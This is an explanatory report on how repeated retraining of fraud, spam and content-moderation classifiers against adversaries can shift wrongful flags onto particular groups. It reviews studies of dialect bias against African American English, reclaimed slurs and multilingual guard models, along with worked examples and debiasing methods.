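# How repeated retraining against adversaries can shift errors onto particular groups

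## What does it mean for harm to build up through retraining?

Online platforms, email providers and banks use machine-learning models, which are programs fitted to past examples, to detect spam, abusive posts and fraud. The people they target are adversaries who change their behaviour to avoid getting caught. Operators respond by retraining, which means fitting the model again on newer data and deploying the new version. A version that catches more spam or fraud may also wrongly flag slightly more harmless users, and those users may belong mostly to one group, such as speakers of a dialect or older bank customers. If successive versions each get slightly worse for the same group, its members can end up with far more wrongful flags than at the start, even though no single update looked like a serious mistake.

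The claim that harm builds up through retraining is about a process that runs over many versions of a model. A gap in error rates between two groups on a single day is consistent with that claim, but it could also have arisen in several other ways.

### One turn of the update cycle

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how the cycle runs inside an anti-fraud department. Users generate data when they buy, sell and register accounts. Human investigators label cases as fraudulent or genuine, which takes them anywhere from minutes to days. Labels also come from outside notices, such as those from card issuers, which can take weeks. Engineers train a model on the labelled cases. A decision system then combines the model's score with hand-written rules and lets each new case through, asks for more verification, or blocks it. (A blocked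 case usually never gets a confirmed label, which is known as the problem of selective labels.) Fraudsters whose attempts fail change the attack until it works, and the new attack leaves traces in the next round of data.

At some point in this loop, an operator has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes one common method, which is to set a "budget", such as a maximum percentage of harmless content wrongly classified, and choose the lowest threshold that stays within it. The paper adds that even the best classifier makes thousands to millions of mistakes when a large social network runs it on every account or action. Such a budget limits the total number of mistakes but not how unevenly they fall across groups.

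Retraining can happen often. Tax and colleagues write that e-commerce companies have the computing power to retrain daily. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that drafts fraud investigations for human experts. The system retrains itself when the share of its analyses that the experts accept, averaged over seven days, trends downward and falls 5% below its stable level after the previous update. Over 90 days it recovered from two such declines, and acceptance settled at 86% after the first retraining and peaked at 87% after the second. Between rounds, staff can add a description of a new scam to the system's knowledge base with almost no delay. The acceptance rate pools all cases, so it could hold steady or improve while errors on a small group of customers increased.

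Retraining is a response to distribution shift, a change over time in the cases a system handles or in how their features relate to the right answer. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, give the standard definitions. Write X for the features of a case and Y for its correct label:

- Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of cases, while P(Y | X) stays fixed. More older customers start applying for accounts online, for instance, but the signs of a fraudulent application are what they were.
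- Concept shift, which most authors call concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X): the same features now point to a different answer. A phrase that once appeared mainly in ordinary messages becomes a favourite of scammers.
- Label shift, or prior shift, is a change in P(Y), as when fraud simply becomes more common.

Usage of "concept drift" varies. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, use it for any change in the joint distribution of features and labels, and describe phishing detectors as slowly becoming obsolete under it. They add that when P(Y | X) changes, the operator has to rebuild the model but may not yet have enough new data to do so reliably. That shortage is presumably worst for small groups, which contribute the fewest new examples.

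Adversaries are only one source of shift. Tax and colleagues distinguish adversarial drift, which fraudsters cause in order to beat the system, from natural drift, which comes from seasons, unexpected events or changes to the platform. An update to a fraud check at login can also change the population that reaches a second check at payment.

Retraining on an adversary's newest material can hurt honest users even in a very simple system. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) trained a spam filter on fresh spam combined with progressively older legitimate mail. In one person's mailbox, missed spam nearly disappeared but errors on legitimate mail rose sharply, because the filter had learned date-related cues and was separating new messages from old ones. Removing those cues prevented most of the damage. In a second mailbox, with known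 cues already removed, a filter retrained on only one class of mail still got worse at the other. This evidence is old, comes from only two mailboxes, and compares kinds of error rather than groups of people, but it clearly shows that an update can reduce one kind of error while increasing another.

### Wrongful flags and missed cases

A system that sorts cases into harmful and harmless can make two kinds of error. The counts below, for 10,000 applications to open a bank account, are invented.

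| | System flags it | System lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (9,900) | False positive: 495 | True negative: 9,405 |
| Harmful (100) | True positive: 60 | False negative: 40 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The share of flags that are wrong is a separate measure, and in this table it is 495 out of 555, or 89%. It is this high because harmful cases are rare, so even a modest false positive rate produces mostly wrongful flags. These proportions are realistic. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) studies applications to a large retail bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent, and reports that banks usually require a false positive rate of no more than 5%, for fear of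 driving customers away.

To compare groups, an auditor computes these rates for each one. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a toolkit for such audits, bases the choice of rate on what happens after a flag. If flagged people receive help, false negatives matter most, because the people missed go without it. If the action can hurt people, as blocking an account or deleting a post can, false positives matter most. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) calls the corresponding test predictive equality, which requires that harmless people be equally likely to be flagged in every group. The test ignores false negatives, as *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out, so a moderation system could pass while missing most of the abuse aimed at one group.

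A more serious objection is that equal false positive rates may be the wrong goal. Long (2020) argues this in *Fairness in machine learning*, using the example of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested, COMPAS labelled 44.9% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Yet the scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested equally often. The groups' base rates differed, with 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants rearrested. When scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, the group with the higher base rate ends up with the higher false positive rate. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves a related result: if base rates differ and a flag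 is equally likely to be correct in each group, the groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that the best available rule for equalizing false positive rates has to use different thresholds for different groups.

The objection is strongest against inferring unfairness from a single gap between groups. It is weaker against tracking change. If a group's base rate is steady and its false positive rate climbs from one version to the next, a difference in base rates cannot explain the climb. The objection applies again when fraud in a group's name becomes more common, because a well-calibrated new version may then flag more of that group's harmless members. A falling false positive rate is not proof of better treatment either, since *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that making predictions about a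 group less accurate can lower that rate.

### Twenty small steps

In a hypothetical example, two groups use a platform, and harmless users in both start with a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged. The smaller group makes up 10% of users and 10% of harmless cases. At each of 20 releases, its false positive rate rises by 5% relative to the previous release, while the larger group's rate stays the same.

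| Release | Smaller group | Larger group | Overall | Group gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.28% | 1.00% | 1.03% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.63% | 1.00% | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| 15 | 2.08% | 1.00% | 1.11% | 1.08 |
| 20 | 2.65% | 1.00% | 1.17% | 1.65 |

The smaller group's final rate is 1% × 1.05²⁰, or 2.65%. The overall rate is the weighted average, 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 2.65%, or about 1.17%. Out of a million harmless cases, the smaller group's wrongful flags rise from 1,000 to about 2,650, and its share of all wrongful flags rises from 10% to nearly 23%.

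An operator watching the overall rate would have little reason to worry, because the first release moves it by 0.005 percentage points. Even someone who tested the smaller group separately could miss its 0.05-point rise, since with 10,000 labelled harmless cases from the group for each version, the random error on the difference between two versions is about 0.14 points. Comparing each release with the one before would give little reason for concern at any of the twenty releases. Comparing each release with a frozen baseline, here the rate at the start, makes the rise clear well before the end. Aequitas allows users to adopt an "80% rule", which requires the ratio between two groups' rates to stay between 0.8 and 1.25, and the example breaks that rule at release 5.

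Twenty releases take under three weeks for an operator that retrains daily, and about two and a half years at JD.com's pace of two retrainings in 90 days.

Real users can also leave, which makes the overall rate even less informative. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) analyses a model of repeated classification in which users the system misclassifies are more likely to quit. As the badly served group shrinks, its errors count for less in the average, so overall accuracy can improve while the disparity grows. If the smaller group in the invented example had shrunk to 5% of users by release 20, the overall rate would be 1.08% rather than 1.17%.

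### Three histories behind the same gap

Suppose an auditor tests only release 20 and finds error rates of 2.65% for the smaller group and 1% for the larger one. The smaller group's rate may have been 2.65% since the first version, in which case the disparity is lasting but retraining neither created nor worsened it. Studies have found that moderation models wrongly flag African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans, more often than other English. These findings show that a disparity exists, but a single comparison cannot show when it arose.

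Alternatively, release 20 may have been a single bad release after nineteen in which the groups had equal error rates. Errors sometimes jump for ordinary reasons. In one run of the spam experiments, errors on legitimate mail rose abruptly, and 26 of the 60 misclassified messages were newsletters the recipient had recently subscribed to, from outlets such as the *New York Times* and CNN. Tax and colleagues expect a spike of false positives whenever a platform change makes genuine customers look unusual to a system that looks for outliers. An operator can usually trace such a jump to its cause and reverse it.

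A cumulative shift is the history in the table above: a rise in one group's error rate, relative to others, that builds up over several versions. To demonstrate one in full, and to pin it on the contest with adversaries, a study has to show three things:

1. One group's error rate rose across successive versions.
2. It rose by more than other groups' error rates did.
3. Adapting to adversaries caused the difference.

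If the larger group's false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.4% while the smaller group's stays at 1%, the gap between them widens by 0.6 points, but neither group is worse off. If both rates rise from 1% to 2.65%, both groups are worse off, but no errors have shifted between them. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, therefore report each group's own change alongside the change in the gap. In each period, they run the updated model and the unchanged first model on the same new cases and subtract the first model's gap from the updated model's. They then average these differences over time. They warn that a gap can shrink because performance got worse for one group. Averaging also understates how far a slowly growing gap has widened by the latest release. In the invented example, it would give a widening of about 0.7 points, less than half the gap at release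 20.

Cause is the hardest part to establish, because group disparities can change for reasons unrelated to adversaries, sometimes without any change to the model. *Fairness Drift* (2026) describes this in property valuation, where assigned values stay fixed while cheap and expensive segments of the market appreciate at different speeds. Changes in prevalence have a more limited effect. According to *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026), if only the share of positive cases within a group changes, a fixed classifier's error rates for that group do not change. The proportion of the group that it flags can still change, so a change in that proportion alone does not show that error rates have shifted.

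Holzinger and Colletti's evaluation method helps separate changes in the model from changes in the cases. They test every version on the data from every period and arrange the results in a grid. With a separate grid for each group, an auditor could compare versions on the same period's data to see the effect of each update, or compare one version's results across periods to see the effect of time.

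Even if new versions clearly changed the gaps between groups, adversaries might not be the cause, because ordinary retraining changes those gaps too. In hospital data, with no adversaries involved, *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reports that adding records from three other hospitals cut the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served subgroups from 0.329 to 0.050 at one site and raised it from 0.198 to 0.448 at another, probably because the samples were small. To isolate the effect of adapting to adversaries, a study needs to compare updates that differ only in that adaptation. A researcher can hold the fraudsters' behaviour fixed in a simulation, while the operator of a live system could train a parallel series of versions without the adversaries' newest cases and test both series on the same harmless users.

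## Whose speech do moderation systems wrongly flag?

Researchers have most closely studied the gap in wrongful flags between African American English (AAE) and the English that white Americans mostly write. The evidence begins in 2019, and later studies cover other dialects, other languages and LGBTQ users who reclaim slurs. The quality of this research varies a good deal, and some of the best-known numbers are based on very few tweets.

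### Two studies from 2019

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that many researchers use to train abuse detectors. One, the Davidson dataset, holds about 25,000 tweets, which paid online workers sorted into hate speech, offensive language or neither. The other, the Founta dataset, holds about 100,000 tweets labeled hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

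The training labels themselves correlated with dialect. In the Davidson dataset, the correlation between a tweet's estimated probability of being in African American English (AAE) and the label "offensive" was 0.42. In the Founta dataset, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.36. Sap and colleagues trained a neural classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the Davidson-trained classifier called 46.3% of AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned tweets, meaning those whose wording resembles that of white Americans. The Founta-trained classifier wrongly called 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets abusive.

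Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, and on the Davidson dataset it was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) provides the likely explanation. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test portion as toxic, so a classifier that flags nearly everything in AAE will usually agree with them. Only 49 AAE tweets were labelled harmless, so the 46% false positive rate has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The gap between the two dialects is still far too wide to be due to chance, and the Founta dataset also shows a gap.

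Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on unlabelled tweets. In a corpus of 56 million, AAE tweets were about twice as likely as white-aligned ones to be flagged as offensive or abusive. In tweets from 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, those by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as offensive. These differences in flagging rates are differences in error rates only if the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups, which Sap and colleagues state as an assumption.

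Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether the pattern held beyond those two datasets. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five datasets and applied the classifiers to 1.1 million tweets from users who mostly write African American English and 14.5 million from users who mostly write white-aligned English. For each comparison, they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group.

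| Training dataset | Label | AAE users' tweets flagged | White-aligned users' tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Founta (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta (2018) | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |
| Waseem (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
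| Golbeck (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

The gap reversed in only one comparison, for the label "racism" in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, which the classifier applied to at most 0.3% of tweets. The largest disparities came from the dataset that Davidson had built two years earlier. The gap also appears in the spam row, so the problem is not confined to judgements about offence. But as with the 56-million-tweet corpus, nobody had checked which of these tweets were abusive, so the table compares flag rates, not false positive rates.

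### Guessing a dialect from a tweet

Twitter users do not declare a dialect, so researchers infer it from their words. Nearly all of this literature relies on one model, which the computer scientist Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. They gathered 59.2 million American tweets with location data and matched each one to census figures on the racial make-up of the surrounding block group, a small area. Then they picked out words typical of areas with a particular make-up and fitted a language model to them. The model estimates what share of a tweet's language is typical of black, white, Hispanic or Asian neighbourhoods. Researchers usually count a tweet as AAE when the black share is at least 80%. Davidson and colleagues applied that cut-off to each user's average over all of their tweets.

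The model's estimate of African American English (AAE) is a weak stand-in for race. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between this estimate and the race that survey participants reported. Many African Americans write AAE only in some settings or never, and some people who write it are not African American.

Some of the measured disparity may be circular, because the model that identifies AAE and the abuse detectors both react to vocabulary. If a certain word pushes a tweet both into the AAE group and over the threshold for abuse, the method will produce a disparity partly by construction. Davidson and colleagues concede that this may have inflated their results. The survey data avoid this problem because participants stated their own race. With these data, the ratio between the groups' flagging rates in Sap and colleagues' study drops from about 2 to 1.5. *Challenges in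 Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used 12,000 tweets from the same survey and a stronger classifier, which flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. Dialect inference therefore doesn't explain the whole disparity, though the disparity may be smaller than the headline "twice as likely".

### Tests of newer systems

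In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran the freely available classifier toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for Standard American English. On a separate scale for "identity hate", AAE scored almost nine times as high. A larger share of AAE tweets was flagged at every threshold except the extremes, so an operator could not close the gap by choosing a different threshold for everybody.

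Ghimire's benchmark takes its tweets and dialect estimates from Blodgett's older corpus. One sample tweet celebrates a college football championship from 2013, and slang has changed since then. The calculation also treats all 20,000 tweets as harmless, though some surely were not. Half of the AAE tweets scored below about 0.05, so the typical one would pass at any ordinary threshold, and a minority with high scores pulls the average up.

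Commercial services are harder to study because outsiders cannot inspect them. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, sent comments to four services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective (a toxicity scorer from Jigsaw, a Google sister company), Google's cloud moderation service and Clarifai. The share of comments flagged varied most with the sexual orientation mentioned. For OpenAI's service, it differed by 13.2 percentage points between comments about heterosexual people and comments about everyone else, compared with gaps of 5.1 points for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability.

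These groups are the people a comment mentions, who may not be the people who wrote it. The measure also counts all flags, right or wrong, and comments about gay people may well include more real abuse. Achara and Chhabra try to correct for this by repeating the comparison among comments with a negative tone, but the correction is rough because a comment can be negative about a group without being abusive. Google's service had the smallest gaps, but it also marked far more comments as unsafe than the other three, and a system that flags a large share of comments about every group will look even-handed on this measure.

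*DIA-HARM* covers far more dialects. In it, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) tested 16 disinformation detectors on 50 varieties of English, from Appalachian to Ghanaian. They used software with 189 grammatical rules to convert standard English into each variety, changing "will join forces" to "finna join forces", for example. On human-written items, F1, a score that combines how many harmful items a detector catches with how many of its flags are correct, fell by 1.4–3.6%. Some language models that had not been trained for the task lost up to 27%.

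It is doubtful how far this applies to real speakers. An automatic check for features of the intended dialect gave the converted text average scores of 0.196 out of 1 for human-written items and 0.101 for AI-written ones. One sample conversion turns "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are". The developers of the conversion software reported that native speakers accepted more than 95% of its output, so the low scores may partly reflect a harsh check. Even so, the detectors' errors may have been due to odd text as much as to dialect. F1 also combines wrongful flags with misses, so the drop does not show whether dialect speakers would face more wrongful flags or more misses. The study is better evidence that detectors rely on surface form than that they silence any one of the 50 groups.

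### Reclaimed slurs

Members of some groups use slurs for their own group as ordinary or affectionate words. The meaning then depends on who is speaking, and a classifier given only the text lacks that information.

HateCheck, a test suite from 2021, pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones that share the same offensive word. One harmless case is "We fought hard for queer rights." *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that in the original tests, two research models and two commercial services flagged about 60% to 82% of the harmless reclaimed-slur cases as hateful. They classified harmless profanity almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues infer that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but very little friendly use of slurs.

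Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a test set called QueerReclaimLex from tweets by users who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They picked potentially harmless uses of slurs that the toxicity classifier Detoxify had rated highly toxic, and replaced the slurs with gaps to make 109 templates. They then filled each gap with several different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged each sentence twice, once as if the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once as if the author did not. The annotators also noted whether the text itself showed that the author was a member of that group.

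All five language models that Dorn and colleagues tested did worst where the text signalled that the speaker was a member of the group, with an F1 of 0.24 or less. Telling the models who was speaking and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little. The result looks somewhat worse than it would in everyday moderation because the posts were chosen for having already fooled one classifier, and because F1 falls steeply when few of the sentences are truly harmful, as one would expect when the speaker is a member of the group. But the models still relied on the presence of a slur, even though the text and the prompt gave them every cue they needed.

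### Silenced and unprotected at once

The evidence suggests that moderation systems can wrongly flag many of a group's posts while also failing to catch abuse against that group.

Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual successor, which native speakers wrote or validated. The tests covered eleven languages. Some cases were harmless but looked like hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The others were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The systems were a keyword list, an ordinary toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to screen the inputs and outputs of other models.

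| System | Error | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Harmless cases flagged | 52.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| | Implicit hate missed | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | Harmless cases flagged | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| | Implicit hate missed | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | Harmless cases flagged | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| | Implicit hate missed | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

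Wrongful flags alone are a misleading measure of fairness. All three systems made the fewest in Hindi, but the keyword list's Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, so they matched nothing in these tests, and the guard models missed much of the hate in Hindi. In Arabic, PolyGuard made more wrongful flags than in any other language and missed more hate than in any other except Hindi.

The evidence for differences between languages is stronger for missed hate than for wrongful flags. PolyGuard's rates of wrongful flags varied across the eleven languages no more than chance would produce in a comparison of so many groups, but its rates of missed hate varied about three times as much as chance would produce. The percentages come from deliberately hard cases, so they don't represent error rates on everyday posts, and the guard models were working outside their main job of judging requests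 to chatbots. All three authors have roles at Tuteliq, a company that builds systems to detect harmful behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in arguing that moderation should attend to behaviour instead of words. The error counts come from public test cases and released code, so that interest is less likely to have affected them than the interpretation.

There is less direct evidence of both failures together for AAE, but Sap and colleagues' 2019 results offer some. Their Founta-trained classifier labeled as acceptable 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had put in one of the three bad categories, but only 4.2% of such AAE tweets. If much of the abuse against African Americans comes from people who write white-aligned English, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, this leniency exposes to abuse the same people whose own posts are wrongly flagged. Polite wording can also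 help abuse escape detection. When Achara and Chhabra had a language model paraphrase comments, changing "Are you really that ignorant?" to "Are you truly that uninformed?", three of the four commercial services cleared most of the comments they had previously flagged. A hand check of 300 harmful comments found that only 35 had become harmless when paraphrased.

### Where the errors come from

Annotators' judgments are the best-tested cause of these errors. Sap and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rate 1,351 tweets, with different workers for each of three versions of the task. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English (AAE) could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% among workers who also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. The share of AAE tweets that workers found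 offensive to themselves fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with the race prompt. It fell less with the dialect prompt, and that drop was not statistically significant.

So labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker. The experiment had no independent standard of offensiveness, and some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so we can't tell from it which labels are right. Three quarters of the workers were white. A 2022 follow-up by Sap's group, summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, points more clearly to prejudice. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, so a single biased annotator can introduce both kinds of error into a model. Hiring annotators who are committed to opposing prejudice may not be enough. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled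 the 2016 Waseem dataset, but the classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on it still applied the label "sexism" to AAE users about twice as often.

The way researchers collect tweets adds to the problem. Abuse is rare, so they search for it using lists of suspect words, some of which are common in AAE. The resulting dataset contains a lot of AAE, nearly all of it from these searches. This may explain why 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set, and 71% of those in the Founta test set, have a toxic label. A classifier trained on such data has hardly any examples of ordinary AAE to learn from. The language models increasingly used for moderation may have a related gap in their training data, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts the share of African American language at between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

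Researchers disagree about which features of African American English (AAE) lead classifiers to flag it. One possibility is grammar. Most language systems are trained only on Standard American English, as Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, so classifiers might flag constructions just because they are unfamiliar. The other possibility is vocabulary, especially profanity and reclaimed slurs.

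Most of the evidence points to vocabulary rather than grammar as the source of these errors. In Davidson and colleagues' data, the reclaimed form of the n-word was fifteen times as frequent among African American English (AAE) users as among white-aligned users. Across all tweets, the classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data labelled AAE tweets "abusive" 2.2 times as often as white-aligned ones, but the ratio fell to 1.3 among tweets containing that word. Among the same tweets, the classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' data labelled white-aligned tweets hate speech more often than AAE ones (64.5% against 57.8%). Zhou and colleagues' standard classifier wrongly flagged 64.7% of harmless tweets with swear words, compared with 16.8% of harmless AAE tweets in general. Lucas and colleagues changed mostly grammar and found fairly small drops in the performance of trained detectors,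 though they tested detection of disinformation rather than abuse.

Vocabulary does not fully explain why classifiers flag AAE more often. Among tweets containing "b*tch", the Founta-trained classifier called 7.4% of AAE users' tweets hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned users' tweets, a larger ratio than for tweets in general. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six scoring methods on four sets of written and spoken English, controlling statistically for parts of speech, broad word categories and meaning. Most of the methods still treated AAE expressions differently. Swearing is also hard to separate from grammar. Sap and colleagues report that the 2019 version of Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although the two sentences mean the same thing in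 AAE, where the swear word functions as a pronoun.

If profanity drives most of the gap, an operator could shrink it without a dialect model by changing its policy so that swearing alone is not an offence. The Founta guidelines counted strongly impolite language as abusive, while HateCheck tests only for hate. That difference probably explains why one set of classifiers wrongly flags harmless swearing and the other does not.

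### Changing the model or changing the labels

Xia and colleagues tried to stop the classifier from using dialect. Their method goes by the name of adversarial training, but the "adversary" is a piece of software and has nothing to do with spammers or fraudsters. One network turns each tweet into a list of numbers. From those numbers, a second network predicts toxicity and a third predicts whether the tweet is AAE. Training alternates between improving the dialect predictor and adjusting the other two networks to minimise

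0.05 × (error in predicting toxicity) + 0.95 × (distance of the dialect prediction from a coin toss).

If it works, the numbers keep what matters for toxicity and lose what reveals dialect.

Zhou and colleagues tried correcting the labels instead. They took AAE tweets labeled toxic and used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite them in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless, reasoning that a change of dialect should not change toxicity. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. They checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84%.

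| Method | Test tweets | AAE false positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding dialect (Xia and colleagues) | Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Hiding dialect (Xia and colleagues) | Davidson | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Relabelling (Zhou and colleagues) | Founta | 16.8% | 12.7% |

The failure on the Davidson tweets means little by itself, because a four-point difference on 49 harmless tweets is about two tweets. But Xia and colleagues also tested 20,000 tweets from Blodgett's corpus, which they assumed were all harmless, and the Davidson-trained model again failed to improve. In its training data, 97% of AAE examples are labelled toxic, so dialect and toxicity are almost the same thing, and a model can hardly learn to ignore dialect while still detecting toxicity. Even on the Founta data, pushing the method further eventually made accuracy collapse.

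Relabelling looks better, with a larger cut in false positives and a loss of less than a point of F1. It also narrowed the gap between African American and white authors in the survey tweets from 5.4 points to 3.7. The most successful automatic method in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, which trains only on the third of the data that a model finds hardest, cut the AAE false positive rate to 13.7% but left the gap between authors at 5.3 points. A developer who tested that method only on inferred dialect would have thought the problem mostly solved. The two teams used different classifiers, so the table is not a fair comparison of their methods. Both teams also scored their models against the labels they suspected of bias. If annotators overstate the toxicity of AAE, as Xia and colleagues note, every false positive rate in the table is too low.

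Zhou and colleagues warn against using their procedure in practice, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and can produce toxic text. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers to do the labelling. For a system that retrains often, this would be a recurring expense, since each new batch of tweets labelled by ordinary annotators could bring back the old association between AAE and toxicity. Neither team tested whether its improvement lasts through a later round of training.

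### Snapshots of different systems

These results don't show whether the disparities have changed over time. AAE tweets were about twice as likely as others to be labeled offensive in 2019, and toxic-bert's average score for AAE was 1.9 times as high in 2025. However, the first ratio compares predicted labels and the second compares average scores, the classifiers are unrelated, and the tweets come from the same old corpus. For harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, the first four systems tested with HateCheck flagged 60% to 82% of cases, and the smallest guard model in Sabadin and colleagues' tests flagged 52%. The lower rate may not reflect progress, because these are also different systems.

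The closest comparison of versions is between Qwen3Guard's small and large models. Sabadin and colleagues measured how reliably each one ranks implicit hate above similar but harmless text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over nine languages, the score was 0.65 for the small model and 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The large model was better on average but more unequal across languages, which illustrates how an upgrade could widen a gap without making any group worse off. However, the two models differ in size, and neither is an update of the other made in response to users' behavior. All of these studies measure disparities, some of them large, at a single point in time. None shows a disparity growing over successive versions of a system, and none links one to an operator's efforts to keep up with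 adversaries.

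## How can adapting to adversaries push errors onto one group?

An operator that fights adversaries can unintentionally raise one group's errors, even without using data on who belongs to which group. Researchers have described at least four ways this can happen. The operator may tighten a rule so that honest people who only just met the old one now fail. It may train a model to withstand attacks and make it less accurate on the hardest cases. It may let the model label its own training data. Wrongly flagged people may also leave or change how they write, which removes their harmless examples from later training data. Most of the evidence consists of theorems and simulations, which show what follows from certain assumptions but not how often those assumptions hold on a working platform.

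### Honest people near the line

Suppose a payment company gives each new customer a trust score and accepts everyone who scores at least 50. Fraudsters learn to resemble honest customers, until many score in the fifties. The company then raises the pass mark to 60. Honest customers who score in the fifties now fail, even though they have not changed.

How much a higher pass mark harms each group depends on where its honest members' scores lie. In this invented example, honest scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The mean is 75 in group A and 70 in group B, and the company raises the pass mark in four equal steps.

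| Pass mark | Honest A rejected | Honest B rejected | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 52.5 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 55 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 57.5 | 4.0% | 10.6% | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 | 2.4 |

Out of 1,000 honest applicants in each group, the final pass mark rejects 61 more in group A than the original one did, and 136 more in group B. The gap between the groups' rejection rates grows more than fivefold in percentage points, but the ratio of group B's rate to group A's shrinks at every step because group A's rate started so close to zero. Group B's acceptance rate falls from 98% of group A's to 90%, which satisfies an 80% rule throughout. An auditor could therefore report a growing disparity, a shrinking one, or none worth mentioning. For harm that builds up, the gap in points seems the best guide, since it reflects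 how many more honest applicants per hundred the rule rejects in group B than in group A.

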